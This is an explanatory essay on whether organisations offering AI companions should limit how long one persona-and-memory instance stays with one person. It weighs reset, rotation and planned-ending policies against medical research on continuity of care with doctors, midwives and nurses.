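# Should deployers cap how long one AI instance stays with one person?

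## What would a cap limit, and what counts as one AI instance?

An AI companion is a chatbot built for continuing conversation with one person, usually for company or emotional support. Most companions run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies sell companions to the public, and care homes, clinics and charities offer them to the people they look after. A companion can keep the same name, manner and store of memories for years, so its deployer, the organisation that offers it, has a policy on how long the relationship lasts, even if an unwritten one. A tenure cap is a policy that ends or changes the relationship after a set time.

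A widower in a care home might have talked to the same AI companion, called Nell, for about forty minutes after supper every evening for two years. Nell can mention his late wife by name, asks after his daughter, and avoids the subject of the hospital, which he dislikes discussing. This example is invented but plausible. At RiverSpring Living, a senior residence in the Bronx, nearly 70 residents joined a pilot of a telephone companion named Meela. One of them, aged 83, talks to it about three times a week, and the medical director receives bullet points from the conversations, according to CBS News' *AI companion helps Bronx senior living facility residents combat loneliness*. Jones reported that Age UK South Gloucestershire, an English charity, offered two chatbots to a 71-year-old widow who had spent two and a half years on a waiting list for a befriender. Evenings are an obvious time for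 such conversations. UC Davis (2026), announcing a study of a companion robot in dementia care, describes them as the hours with fewer staff and greater emotional need.

Suppose the manager of the widower's home wonders whether two years is long enough. Answering that requires first defining what the widower has been talking to for those two years.

### The layers of an instance

An instance is the AI as one person meets it. It consists of a model, a persona, stored memories and the current conversation, and different people control each.

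The model is the least personal part. A developer trains it, many people use it at once, and nothing the widower says alters it. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the model does not learn from a user in real time and that each conversation is separate from all the others. The developer decides when to retire a model. The deployer or its supplier decides which model to use, and can switch to another while keeping the name "Nell".

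The persona is the name, voice and manner. It is often a written description that the software gives the model at the start of each conversation. In *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents with lasting identities, the software stores an identity file separately from the model and reloads it in every new session, so the identity persists in the file rather than in the model's weights. The deployer usually writes the persona, but a user can create one with very little input. Spruill (2026), in *AI is reshaping caregiving. Some see companionship, others warning signs*, describes a Michigan woman who leaned on ChatGPT while caring for her husband through cancer and came to call it "Lloyd", a persona that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had not designed.

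Stored memory is kept outside the language model, because the model is stateless, meaning it retains nothing between one call and the next (*Synthius-Mem*, 2026). Everything the model can use about this particular man has to fit in its context window, the limited stretch of text it takes in at one time. *CALMem* (2026) notes that even a window of two million tokens (word fragments) contains nothing from yesterday's session unless something puts it back in. So the companion's software supplies the past afresh each evening. It could replay every conversation in full, but that gets expensive and eventually outgrows the window. It could keep only the latest messages, but *Synthius-Mem* calculates that after 500 messages, a 20-message window has lost 96% of the conversation. Its other options are to summarise the history or search it for relevant pieces.

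With summaries, the software has a model write a short note after Monday's call, for example that the widower's knee is bad and his daughter is coming on Sunday. The software stores the note in a database under his account and, before he speaks on Tuesday, inserts it into the context together with the persona. The model then produces "How's the knee today?" because the note in its context mentions the knee. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* describes the same step for ChatGPT, in which relevant information from past conversations "may be added to new ones". *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of such designs, classes this as non-parametric memory, meaning information held outside the model's parameters.

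Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the process as a loop. Leaving out goals and feedback from the environment, it comes to two lines:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ))

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ)

Here x is what the person says, a is the reply, M is the memory store, R reads from the store, and U updates it. The model, π, has no time index because it does not change over time, so anything that two years of evenings have changed on Nell's side is in M.

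M is also unstable. Updating it means summarising, merging duplicates and sometimes deleting, and Du warns of "summarization drift", in which each round of compression drops rare details until a bland version of the history remains. An instruction given once on the first day may be gone by the third round. The widower's remark in week one that he would rather not talk about the hospital is the kind of detail that gets lost this way, even without a policy of forgetting.

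More than one party can control this layer. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that users can read, correct and delete what the system remembers, parents have some control over a linked teenager's account, and administrators of an organisation's workspace can manage the settings. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a pause, which keeps the memories but stops using them, and a reset, which permanently deletes them. It also warns that when an organisation's owner switches memory off, this deletes everyone's memories at once. These are general assistants, not companions, but a care home with the same kind of account could use one setting to delete what Nell has stored about every resident.

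The last layer is the current conversation, the text of tonight's call. The widower has more control over this layer than any other because he can hang up. After that, only what the software saved from the call can carry over to tomorrow's.

Philosophers who ask what counts as one AI often use "instance" more narrowly. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) defines a virtual instance as the model running on a single conversation, whatever hardware does the computing. Beckmann and Butlin consider it a strong candidate for what would have a mind, if anything in a language model does. By this count, the widower has talked to about 730 AIs if each call opens a new conversation, and a change of model halfway through a call would add one more. On David Chalmers's rival "thread" view, the same individual continues through such a change. Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously a "model-persona"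 view, which counts all the stretches where one model has the same persona as one individual. Nell would then be a single individual across all 730 evenings, but that individual might also be talking to the woman in the next room.

Others think character matters most. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that a character can survive a change of performer if enough of its dispositions carry over, and compares this to the Dread Pirate Roberts, a fictional pirate whose name and role pass from one man to another. Jonathan Birch denies this for language models because he thinks a transcript is too thin a link between one step of the conversation and the next. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six framings of an AI self, including the weights, the character, and the whole surrounding system.

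A tenure cap doesn't require a general answer to what an AI instance is. It would have to apply to a persona together with its store of memories about one person. For a widower who has talked with the same companion for two years, that pairing is what has lasted. If the cap applied to single conversations, every companion would already comply with any limit longer than an evening. If it applied to the model, the clock would have started before the widower first used the companion.

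### Four clocks

"How long" is ambiguous too. A rule could count the minutes in one sitting, the hours in a day, the age of the stored memories, or the total time one instance has been with one person (tenure). A limit on a sitting or a day's use is a session limit, not a tenure cap.

| Clock | The widower's reading tonight | A possible rule | What the rule would still allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per session | 40 | The call ends after 30 minutes | Ringing straight back, and ten more years of Nell |
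| Hours per day | About two-thirds of an hour | No more than one hour a day | Everything he does now, indefinitely |
| Age of memories | Up to two years | Delete records older than 90 days | The same Nell, with the last three months intact |
| Tenure | Two years | The relationship ends or changes at 24 months | Talking all night, every night, until then |

Someone could therefore stay within a strict daily limit for a decade, or spend ten hours a day with a companion that a six-month cap will soon remove. The widower has spent roughly 490 hours on the line. At ten hours a day, another resident could reach that total in seven weeks and still count as a newcomer under a tenure cap.

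The memory clock is harder to read than the others. Du mentions the simplest version, a rule that records expire after a fixed number of days. But suppose the widower gave his wife's name in the first week, two years ago, and the software has copied it into every summary since. The name is now in a record that is only one day old, so a deployer could follow a 90-day rule exactly without deleting anything that mattered. A rule on memory also has to name the store it applies to, because deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it, as OpenAI and Anthropic both explain.

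Tenure can also be hard to measure. If the supplier replaces the model overnight but keeps the persona and notes, the clock should presumably keep running, since the widower still meets the same Nell. It is less clear how to count the time if he spends three months in hospital and then comes back to her.

### Four policies

A deployer that has chosen how to measure the time must also decide what happens when it runs out. It has four basic options, and the widower would notice something different the next evening under each.

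An instance persists if it keeps the same persona and memories for as long as the person uses the service. For example, when a man rings after supper, his AI, Nell, remembers his daughter's trip and asks whether her train was on time. This is the default if nobody makes a decision, at least until the developer retires the model or the supplier closes.

A reset keeps the product and the persona but erases or blocks the stored memories. Nell has the same voice and way of talking, but asks the resident whether he has any family. He may take this for a fault, or for something like the forgetting he sees in other residents. He can tell Nell about his wife again, and the notes will fill up within a few weeks. The deployer can restore the memories if it only blocked them, but if it erased them, they can only come from him telling Nell again.

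Rotation means replacing the instance with a different persona or model. Suppose a widower's new companion is called Tom. If the deployer passed on the notes, Tom may say he understands the widower was married for a long time, and the widower has to decide how he feels about a stranger knowing that. Without the notes, the widower has to start over with someone who knows nothing about him. A care home that is offered "rotation" therefore knows little about what it is buying unless it also knows whether the notes are passed on.

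With a planned ending, he would have been told on the first evening that the calls would last, say, two years. Nell would have reminded him of the date in the last months, and staff might have used the time to find him a weekly visitor or a card game. On the evening after the last call, he would have known that nobody would answer.

Any of the last three can serve as a tenure cap if it is set to happen after a fixed time with one person. A reset that the widower requests is not a cap, and neither is a rotation caused by the supplier's bankruptcy.

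### Continuity, attachment and dependence

Research on human care already has words for what survives a change of carer. Haggerty and colleagues, in a 2003 review that *Factors affecting the experience of joined-up, continuous primary care* quotes, defined continuity as the degree to which a patient experiences separate healthcare events as coherent, connected and consistent with their medical needs and personal context. They divided it into types. Informational continuity is knowledge of a person's history carried from one encounter to the next, whoever provides the care. It covers personal circumstances and preferences as well as test results, as *Continuity of Care Across Hospital-to-Community Transitions* spells out. Relational continuity is an ongoing relationship between a person and the same carer. (Their remaining type, management continuity, concerns whether different providers follow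 a consistent plan, and matters less here.)

A rotation with notes keeps informational continuity but breaks relational continuity, much as a good handover between two nurses does. A reset has no close match in ordinary care. It would be like seeing what appears to be the same carer, who has lost the file. *Experienced Continuity of Care* describes relational continuity as working through clinicians' growing knowledge of the patient, so by that description a reset damages both kinds. The widower would still have a relationship with Nell in the sense that he remembers it.

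Attachment is an emotional bond that makes a person seek closeness and feel distress at separation. The widower is attached if he watches the clock before the call and is upset when the line is down. Dependence is use or need that continues even though the benefit has faded or other parts of life suffer. He is dependent if he keeps making the calls after they have stopped cheering him, or if he has stopped answering his daughter's calls because they come at the same hour. Either can occur without the other. People form strong bonds that do them no harm, and a man might be unable to fall asleep without a voice he doesn't much care for.

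Another term, parasocial relationship, comes from the study of television. In a 1956 paper in *Psychiatry*, Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl described what they called para-social interaction, in which viewers responded to a presenter as though the two were face to face (Hippel, *Parasoziale Interaktion*, 2003). They distinguished this response, which happens during the programme, from the parasocial relationship, a bond that lasts between programmes. The bond is one-sided, with a figure who does not know the person or cannot return the feeling. Schramm's *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships* attributes the one-sidedness to the channel, which carries the performer's actions to the viewer but cannot carry the viewer's reactions back.

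That no longer holds for Nell. Companions can "talk back", as *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) observes, and what the widower says changes the next sentence he hears and, through the notes, next week's call. The presenter never knew the viewer existed, but Nell's software keeps a file on this man that may be fuller than the care home's. The other half of the parasocial definition may still apply, since it is unclear whether anything on Nell's side can return the feeling. Liu's 2025 review, discussed in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), cautions both that chatbots are more responsive than the original concept allowed for and that this responsiveness tempts researchers to read the exchange as more mutual than it is.

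The dispute over caps comes from two fears. One is that the widower will become dependent on Nell, giving up the common room and then the phone calls from his family, and will find Nell harder to do without each year. The other is that ending the relationship will itself harm a man who has already lost his wife and would now lose his evening company on a date somebody else chose. It is hard to time a cap to avoid both harms, because an early one would end many relationships that would never have gone wrong, while a late one would reach people like the widower when they have the most to lose.

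## What do patients gain from seeing the same carer?

Most of the evidence for letting long relationships continue comes from medicine, especially general practice, where some patients keep the same doctor for decades. Researchers have compared how often people die, go into hospital or have a caesarean under more and less continuous care, and the results mostly favour continuity. How far these results count against a tenure cap depends on what the researchers measured, and they usually didn't measure how long a patient had been with the same carer.

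### How researchers score continuity

The Usual Provider of Care index (UPC) is the share of a patient's visits that went to the doctor he saw most often. If he made N visits in all, and nᵢ of them were to doctor i, then:

UPC = (largest nᵢ) / N

The Bice-Boxerman index also takes account of how the other visits were distributed:

BB = (Σnᵢ² − N) / (N(N − 1))

Suppose a man makes ten visits in a year, seven to one doctor, two to another and one to a third. His UPC is 7/10, or 0.70. His Bice-Boxerman score is (49 + 4 + 1 − 10) / (10 × 9), which is 44/90, or 0.49. This is the chance that two of his visits, picked at random, were to the same doctor. If the other three visits had each been to a different doctor, his UPC would still be 0.70, but his Bice-Boxerman score would drop to 0.47. Both indices would be 1 if he saw only one doctor.

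UPC is the more common of the two, but *Continuity of care in UK primary care*, a review of such measures, found no consensus on which is best. *Continuity in general practice as predictor of mortality* (Sandvik, Hetlevik and colleagues, 2021) quotes national figures of 0.78 for Norway, 0.61 for England and 0.33 for Sweden.

Neither formula accounts for time, so ten visits in ten weeks score the same as ten visits in ten years. If a care home replaced the widower's companion, Nell, with a new persona every New Year's Day, his UPC for each calendar year would still be 1.00. It would fall below that only if the count spanned a changeover. The indices measure how concentrated someone's care is, so a study that relies on them provides little evidence about a cap of a year or more.

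Continuity indices also work badly for people who rarely see a doctor. The Bice-Boxerman formula divides by zero when a patient has only one visit, so researchers tend to set a minimum number of visits. For example, *Relationship between Longitudinal Continuity of Primary Care and Likelihood of Death* (Leleu and Minvielle, 2013) left out French patients who had not seen a primary-care doctor at least twice within six months.

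### Continuity and death rates

Pereira Gray, Sidaway-Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Continuity of care with doctors*, searched for every study comparing measured continuity of care with mortality and found 22, from nine countries. Fifteen used existing records, often insurance claims, four followed patients forward in time, and three compared groups at a single point. None was a randomised trial. In 18 of the 22, greater continuity was associated with significantly lower mortality, and in 16 of those the association was with deaths from all causes. The studies differed too much in their measures and time spans for the reviewers to pool them into one estimate.

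Two of the exceptions measured continuity over a weekend in hospital and over six months, so they hardly tested a relationship between patient and carer. A third compared English general practices rather than individual patients, and found a link only in the least deprived areas.

A 2014 study by Bentler and colleagues of 1,219 older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance scheme, gave conflicting results. When they calculated UPC from insurance claims, the third of patients with the most continuity had 2.3 times the death rate of the third with the least. When they asked patients how long the relationship had lasted, the top third had about half the death rate of the bottom third (a ratio of 0.54). Pereira Gray and colleagues think the results differ because claims count contacts and miss the quality of the relationship. That may be part of the reason, but people in decline also see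 the same doctor repeatedly, which would produce a high UPC shortly before death. And one of the patient-reported measures, whether they kept to the same place of care, also linked more continuity to a higher death rate. Still, the result for duration favours continuity, and duration is the measure closest to tenure.

The results are similar in primary care alone, where there were 13 studies by July 2019, again all observational. Of the twelve that measured deaths from all causes, nine found fewer deaths with more continuity, two found no significant effect, and the other was Bentler's. The thirteenth found fewer deaths from coronary heart disease. Ten of the 13 were also among Pereira Gray's 22, so this is only partly independent confirmation. None of the 13 measured informational continuity separately, so they can't show whether good notes would have done as well as a familiar doctor.

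Engström, André and colleagues (2025), in *Personal GP continuity improves healthcare outcomes in primary care populations*, reviewed 18 studies of ordinary GP patients, four of which measured deaths, in 5.6 million people. They concluded that higher continuity probably reduces premature mortality by 10–15%, but rated their certainty as moderate because other differences between patients could explain some of the reduction.

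A less encouraging Finnish study from the same year, *Continuity of care and mortality in patients with type 2 diabetes* (Mellanen, Kauppila and colleagues, 2025), followed 11,020 people aged 60 and over and, unusually, included those who rarely or never saw a GP. Its figures suggest that seeing a GP at all matters far more than seeing the same one. People with no appointments died at about 2.5 times the rate of the general population of the same age and sex, and people with one appointment at about 3.6 times. Among everyone else, seeing the same GP made little difference. The death rate was 1.15 times the general rate in the quarter with the least continuity, 0.97 and 0.92 times in the middle two, and 1.21 times in the quarter with the most.

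However, Mellanen and colleagues measured continuity during the same years in which they counted deaths. Patients who died early had little time to make a second appointment, and dying patients may have seen one GP constantly. Both effects would exaggerate the high death rates among patients with the least and the most continuity.

### Fifteen years with the same doctor

The study by Sandvik and colleagues is the most relevant to a tenure cap because it measured continuity in years rather than by visit patterns. Nearly everyone in Norway has a named GP, and a national register records how long each pairing has lasted. The researchers grouped the 4.55 million people who did not change GP during 2018 by how long they had had that GP, and compared deaths during the year.

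| Years with the same GP | People | Mean age | Relative odds of death, unadjusted | Relative odds of death, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 609,577 | 35.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2–3 | 868,490 | 36.6 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| 4–5 | 647,761 | 38.2 | 1.34 | 0.90 |
| 6–10 | 955,974 | 39.8 | 1.60 | 0.85 |
| 11–15 | 667,154 | 38.9 | 1.66 | 0.81 |
| Over 15 | 804,022 | 56.3 | 4.03 | 0.75 |

The last column compares each group with people in their first year with a GP, after allowing for the patient's age, sex, education, country of birth, recorded illnesses, location and frequency of visits, and for several characteristics of the doctor. Fewer than 1% of the sample died that year, so the odds of death are close to the risk. A figure of 0.75 means that patients who had had their GP for more than 15 years had seven or eight deaths for every ten among the same number of similar first-year patients. Their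 odds of an emergency admission (0.72) and an out-of-hours visit (0.70) were also lower.

If the relationship itself causes these benefits, limiting GPs to two years with each patient would be a bad idea, because patients would miss the larger benefits shown below the second row of the table.

Norway's handling of patient records matters for rotation. Group practices share electronic records, and when a patient changes GP, the new GP usually gets the old record. So most patients in the first row had a doctor who could read their history, and any benefit from a longer relationship was in addition to what the records provided.

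Sandvik and colleagues argue that the steady gradient indicates causation. It is some evidence of that, but whatever makes people stay put could also produce a gradient. (A survey of 8,068 older Americans, which they cite, linked longer ties with a doctor to fewer hospital admissions but found no such gradient.) The two columns of odds show that adjustment turns a fourfold excess of deaths into a deficit of a quarter. Age must account for much of that change, and the registers record age accurately. They record other factors badly or not at all. The illness score leaves out psychiatric conditions, and the adjustment did not cover income, smoking or marriage. Someone who has had the same GP for 16 years has probably also kept the same home, and perhaps the same spouse and neighbours, and any of these might help keep them alive.

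GPs with long-standing patients were also more often qualified specialists in general practice and had fewer free places on their lists, which suggests that patients wanted them. Sandvik and colleagues adjusted for both. But *Continuity of care in general practice in Norway* points out that patients can switch GP twice a year, so their preferences may bias the comparison, and that being on a doctor's list does not mean seeing that doctor every time.

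Another problem with the sample is that Sandvik and colleagues excluded 748,058 people who changed GP during 2018. Someone who died in March had less time to change GP than someone who lived until December, so the exclusion was more likely to remove people who survived the year than people who died. If patients who had recently joined a GP were also the most likely to change again, this would make short relationships look more dangerous than they are. The published tables do not show how large the effect is.

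Illness can bias the visit-based studies in either direction. A patient who gets worse may need several specialists or move nearer to family, which lowers continuity before death and makes low continuity look harmful. Or a worried GP may insist on seeing the patient personally, which raises continuity before death and makes high continuity look harmful. One remedy is to measure continuity first and count deaths only afterwards. Five of Pereira Gray's 22 studies had this design, and four others ran extra analyses that removed the overlap or added a time lag. The association held in all of those extra analyses. In *Continuity of care, measurement and association with hospital admission and mortality*, Hetlevik, Holmås and Monstad (2021) argue that scoring each patient separately may exaggerate the benefit. They added an index calculated for a GP's whole list, since one person's failing health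 hardly changes an average over a thousand patients.

Some real benefit probably remains after all these corrections, given how many countries the association turns up in. Its size is much less certain.

### What the trials randomised

Randomisation deals with both stable lives and hidden illness, because chance decides who keeps the same carer. A trial published in 1984 randomised 776 men aged 55 and over at a Veterans Administration clinic in the United States. Men in the continuity group routinely saw the same provider. For the others, the clinic deliberately disrupted continuity. Each appointment carried a one-in-three chance of a different provider, and a man who had seen the same provider twice in a row got a new one the next time, which is close to a tenure cap of two visits.

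Over 18 months, the rate of emergency admissions was 20% in the continuity group and 39% in the other group. Hospital stays averaged 15.5 days in the continuity group, compared with 25.5 in the other. The men with a regular provider also thought their providers were more knowledgeable and thorough.

These are large effects, but they come from older men at one clinic four decades ago. Changing the provider at least every third visit is also much more disruptive than changing once a year, so the trial is evidence against constant rotation but doesn't settle the two-year question. Pereira Gray and colleagues knew of only three completed randomised trials of continuity with doctors. All three found benefits over fairly short periods, but none involved existing relationships. A trial that did would be hard to justify, because it would separate people from doctors they had known for years.

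Maternity care has far more randomised evidence. *Midwife continuity of care models versus other models of care* (Sandall, Fernandez Turienzo and colleagues, 2024) combined 17 trials with 18,533 women. The trials compared care from one midwife or a small team throughout pregnancy and birth with other arrangements, such as care led by an obstetrician or shared among several professionals. According to Cochrane's summary of the review, *Are midwife continuity of care models versus other models of care*, midwife continuity probably raised the share of spontaneous vaginal births from 66% to 70% and lowered caesareans from 16% to 15%. It may also have reduced episiotomies from 23% to 19%. The preterm birth rate was 6% in both groups, and the evidence on newborn deaths was too limited to draw a conclusion. The previous edition of the review had reported fewer preterm births with midwife continuity,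 but the reviewers no longer found this after correcting an error and updating the data.

Women who had continuous midwifery care generally reported better experiences. In one trial they felt more in control and better able to cope. In another they scored no differently from other women on psychosocial measures, although their midwives were very successful at getting those with mental health problems into treatment.

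It is hard to tell how much of this came from continuity, because the trials tested a whole package in which women got more midwifery and less obstetric care as well as a midwife they knew. Sandall and colleagues also compared trials of a single main midwife with trials of a team, often four to eight midwives, and found no difference in the main outcomes. If that holds more widely, people may do as well with a few carers they know as with one. A care home could copy that arrangement by introducing the widower to two or three companions from the start, so that losing one would not leave him with a stranger.

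A midwife and patient know roughly when their relationship will end, and it still seems to do some good. The trials therefore support continuity within a limited period, which a tenure cap could allow.

### What would carry over to an AI

A companion like Nell does not examine or prescribe, so nobody should expect it to cut the widower's risk of death by a quarter. The way continuity helps patients might still carry over, but the medical evidence on how it helps is thinner. The mortality studies in primary care did not test mechanisms directly. The explanations they propose are mostly that the doctor comes to know more about the patient, the patient comes to trust the doctor, and the doctor takes more responsibility.

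Sandvik and colleagues cite a survey of 133 Norwegian GPs in which Per Hjortdahl found that it took at least a year, and often five, to build up extensive knowledge of a patient. Much of that knowledge never reaches the file, because a doctor writes down only a fraction of what happens in a consultation. A doctor may remember that a man looked away when his marriage came up, for example, but not record it. Sandall and colleagues report the argument that good records cannot make up for the lack of an ongoing relationship. This is plausible for human carers, since the next carer receives the file but not what the first carer left unrecorded.

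Nell has no such remainder, because two years of evenings have changed only the memory store on the AI's side. If the deployer copies the whole store to a new persona, Tom, and keeps the same model, Tom will know everything Nell knew. A new persona can therefore provide this part of continuity if it has the complete record. A one-page summary might leave out the widower's wish not to talk about the hospital, and a different model might use the same notes less well.

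The Norwegian figures therefore probably overstate the harm of rotating AI instances. Even if the figures are entirely causal, part of what patients lost by changing GP was knowledge that nobody had written down. Full notes would pass that knowledge to the next instance.

The AI's record might never include some of what a doctor would know about a patient. Engström and colleagues mention that a GP who sees someone repeatedly can compare how he looks and behaves today with how he normally does. Nell could notice that the widower was speaking more slowly than last winter only if the software had stored something about how he spoke, which a summary of what he said would not include.

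Trust is different because it belongs to the patient, and copying a file does not transfer it. People who see a regular clinician report significantly higher trust, according to *The hidden impact of workforce instability on patient trust*. Engström and colleagues cite a study in which it took eight consultations with the same GP before a patient had an even chance of calling the relationship "deep". The widower might admit to Nell that he has been skipping his tablets, because he has learned over two years how she reacts. Tom could read about the tablets in the notes, but the widower might not confide in him next time.

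Trust, then, requires the same instance, or at least what the widower takes to be the same one, as well as the same record. A reset would damage his trust because the voice he knows would ask whether he had ever been married. A change of model behind the same name and notes might not disturb it, but he would then be trusting a system he had never dealt with, whereas a patient's trust in a GP rests on experience of that GP's judgement.

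The value of this trust also depends on what it leads to. In medicine, it can lead patients to take their treatment and to disclose problems that the doctor then deals with. If the widower tells Nell about the tablets and no nurse hears of it, his trust has done him little good. Closeness has drawbacks with doctors too. Engström and colleagues warn that a GP may become reluctant to raise difficult topics, which can delay a diagnosis that a newcomer might have made.

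Sandall and colleagues also say that patients feel less stress and anxiety when they expect a carer they know to look after them. An AI that persists could offer that expectation, as long as the supplier stays in business. A cap would start to erode it when the widower learned the end date, perhaps long before the last call. Midwifery suggests that people can cope with a known end, but a midwife's care ends for a reason the woman shares, while the widower would still want company after the cap for the same reason as before.

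Responsibility is the hardest mechanism to transfer to an AI. Ian McWhinney, whom Sandvik and colleagues cite, described continuity as an implicit contract in which the GP takes personal responsibility for the patient's medical needs. Hjortdahl found that doctors' sense of responsibility for a patient increased about fivefold in the first year and sixteenfold over five years. Nothing comparable builds up in Nell's model, which is the same after two years as on the first evening. The software can imitate some of the results, for example by storing a reminder to ask about the knee, but Tom could follow the same reminder.

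A member of staff can be responsible for the widower, and could stay in that role whether or not Nell is replaced. But giving somebody the title would not be enough. In 2014, 139 British practices tried assigning a named GP to each patient aged 75 and over. Sandvik and colleagues note that two years later, patients were no more likely than before to see the same doctor, and emergency admissions had not fallen.

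## When does a change of carer help, and when does it harm?

Hospitals have long rotated carers, and the best-known account of why they might want to comes from a London teaching hospital in the late 1950s. Menzies Lyth (1961), in *Nurses Under Stress*, recalled that the matron wanted a new method of allocating student nurses to practical work. The hospital turned to the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, which applied psychoanalytic ideas to organisations. SysCoI's *Isabel Menzies Lyth and the functioning of social systems as a defence* (2021) reports that senior staff feared the existing system would break down because they could not both staff the wards and train the students.

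Isabel Menzies published the full study in 1960 and treated the allocation problem as a symptom. The students felt worry, guilt, shame and strain, and she traced much of this to being close to people who were ill and might die. The hospital's routines kept students from getting too close to patients. Each student worked through a list of tasks, such as taking temperatures, for most of a ward instead of looking after a few patients all day, and the hospital moved her from ward to ward during her training.

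Menzies thought this protection had serious drawbacks. Rafferty and Traynor quote her conclusion that the system removed the relationships that made nurses anxious, but did little to develop a nurse's "capacity to tolerate and deal more effectively with the anxiety". The system also removed much of the reward of nursing, since a student who did one task for thirty patients rarely saw that she had helped any of them recover. Many nurses left, often before finishing their training, according to a 2020 review of *The Functioning of Social Systems as a Defence against Anxiety* in the *Prison Service Journal*.

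This study looked at one hospital through psychoanalytic theory, with no comparison ward and no measure of how the patients fared. But nursing later moved the other way. In the late 1960s, Marie Manthey and her colleagues at the University of Minnesota's hospital introduced primary nursing, in which one nurse plans a patient's care from admission to discharge and is responsible for it. Other nurses follow her plan when she is off duty, so she stays responsible for the patient without always being there.

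When a care home decides how long the widower may keep Nell, it has no student nurse to protect, but its managers may still be uncomfortable that a resident is attached to a machine. A tenure cap would relieve their discomfort without anyone finding out whether the attachment was hurting him, which is close to what Menzies objected to.

Nursing homes still disagree about whether to rotate aides. Some use consistent assignment, where the same aide looks after the same residents on nearly every shift. Others rotate aides between groups of residents, which spreads the most demanding work fairly and means that more staff know each resident when someone is off sick. Reviews by Rahman, Straker and Manning in 2009 and by Roberts, Nolet and Bowers in 2015 found mixed results for consistent assignment, which campaigns to improve American nursing homes have promoted. Homes often introduced it alongside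 other reforms, and researchers defined "consistent" in different ways, so its own effect is hard to isolate.

### The case for fresh eyes

The best argument for changing carers is that someone who has known a patient for years may stop noticing things. Testing this requires patients who changed doctors for reasons unrelated to their health, which is mostly the case when a practice closes.

In *Discontinuity in Care* (2019), Simonsen, Skipper and colleagues used Danish records from 1998 to 2015 to follow 811,649 adults from two years before their general practice closed to two years after. They compared this group with 877,547 similar people whose practices would close three years later, and measured how much more the first group's care changed. Denmark guarantees everyone a GP, and the new GP receives the old records unless the patient objects.

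After changing doctor, the patients saw a GP about as often as before, but between 25 and 100 more in every 10,000 started drugs for high blood pressure, high cholesterol and diabetes, which often go undiagnosed. They also used emergency doctors outside office hours more often.

Simonsen and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of having a different doctor from the effect of changing doctors. They estimated each practice's habits from patients who had moved between practices before any closure, and calculated how much of the overall effect those habits would explain. They attributed the rest to disruption.

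| Outcome | Total change | Due to the new doctor's habits | Due to the disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing a GP at all | 0% | +6% | −6% |
| Starting a blood pressure drug (ACE inhibitor) | +48% | +3% | +44% |
| Starting a statin for cholesterol | +24% | +5% | +19% |
| Starting metformin for diabetes | +31% | +11% | +20% |
| Seeing a specialist in private practice | −1% | +11% | −12% |
| Using an emergency doctor | +7% | 0% | +7% |

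Percentages are relative to the average before the closure. The ACE inhibitor row does not add up exactly because of rounding.

Aarhus BSS's *Getting a new physician could be good for your health* reports the researchers' explanation that the old doctor had grown used to the patient, while the new one did a routine check-up and found what the old one had missed.

That is plausible, but the disruption column contains everything that the doctors' usual habits do not explain. The increase in new prescriptions was about three times as large when the old doctor had apparently retired as when the practice closed for another reason. Doctors nearing retirement may have left their successors a backlog of undiagnosed illness. If so, a patient whose GP was in mid-career would gain less from a change.

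Starting a drug also doesn't necessarily make a patient healthier. Hospital admissions for heart disease and diabetes rose by about 9% after a closure, and admissions for cancer rose by up to 30%. Simonsen and colleagues attribute these increases to better detection, because a change of doctor is unlikely to cause any of these diseases so quickly. This is convincing for cancer, but some of the extra admissions for heart disease and diabetes could equally have come from a new doctor managing a known illness less well.

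New diagnoses can also come from the new doctor's habits rather than a fresh look at the patient. *Primary Care Physician Practice Styles and Patient Care* compared Medicare patients whose new doctors practised more or less intensively. The patients had all changed doctors because their previous ones had retired or moved away. The new doctor's style had a large effect on how much care patients received and how many conditions they had on record.

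If the deployer replaces the Nell persona with Tom but keeps the same model and notes, Tom will probably overlook much the same things in an old man's conversation as Nell did. Changing the model would be more like changing doctors, and the deployer could do that while keeping Nell's persona.

### Trust and late cancer diagnoses

Familiarity could be most harmful when an early symptom is easy to explain away. *Progress with relationship continuity 2012, a British perspective* (2012) describes Vedsted and Olesen's suggestion that a trusted doctor's early reassurance might keep a patient with cancer from coming back when the symptoms persist.

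Ridd, Santos Ferreira and colleagues (2015), in *Patient–doctor continuity and diagnosis of cancer*, used English GP records to check whether patients who mostly saw one doctor waited longer for a cancer diagnosis. They studied patients aged 40 and over with breast, colorectal or lung cancer, and measured the time to diagnosis from the first relevant symptom recorded in the year before it. Patients with more continuity had slightly later diagnoses of colorectal cancer, but there was no clear difference for the other two cancers.

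In the study's secondary analysis of colorectal and lung cancer, seeing the same doctor more consistently before the first consultation about a symptom was associated with a later diagnosis, while doing so afterwards was associated with an earlier one. A doctor who knows the patient well may be slower to take a new complaint seriously, but better placed to notice that it has not gone away. The effects were small, and the study included only people who turned out to have cancer, so it cannot show how often a familiar doctor was right to reassure a patient.

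If the same holds for a companion, the widower does best when someone new looks at an early sign and someone familiar follows it up. Replacing the familiar party gives him the new look but loses the familiar follow-up.

### Losing a doctor in the United States

American patients fared worse than Danish ones. *The value of relationships in healthcare* (Sabety, 2023) studied Medicare patients who lost a long-standing primary-care doctor for reasons unrelated to their own health. Deaths rose by 4%, emergency department visits by 4% and hospital admissions by 3%. The increases were larger among patients who had been with their doctor longer.

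Both sides of the argument about caps can use that last result. Long relationships seem to be worth more to patients, which is a reason not to end them, but losing them also does more harm, which is a reason to stop them from getting long, particularly if the supplier may close one day anyway. Rosenbaum (2025), in *Immeasurable Excellence*, an essay in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, raises the same puzzle and quotes Sabety's caution that the study shows only "what happens when people lose an existing relationship". The study did not compare these patients with people who had never had a regular doctor.

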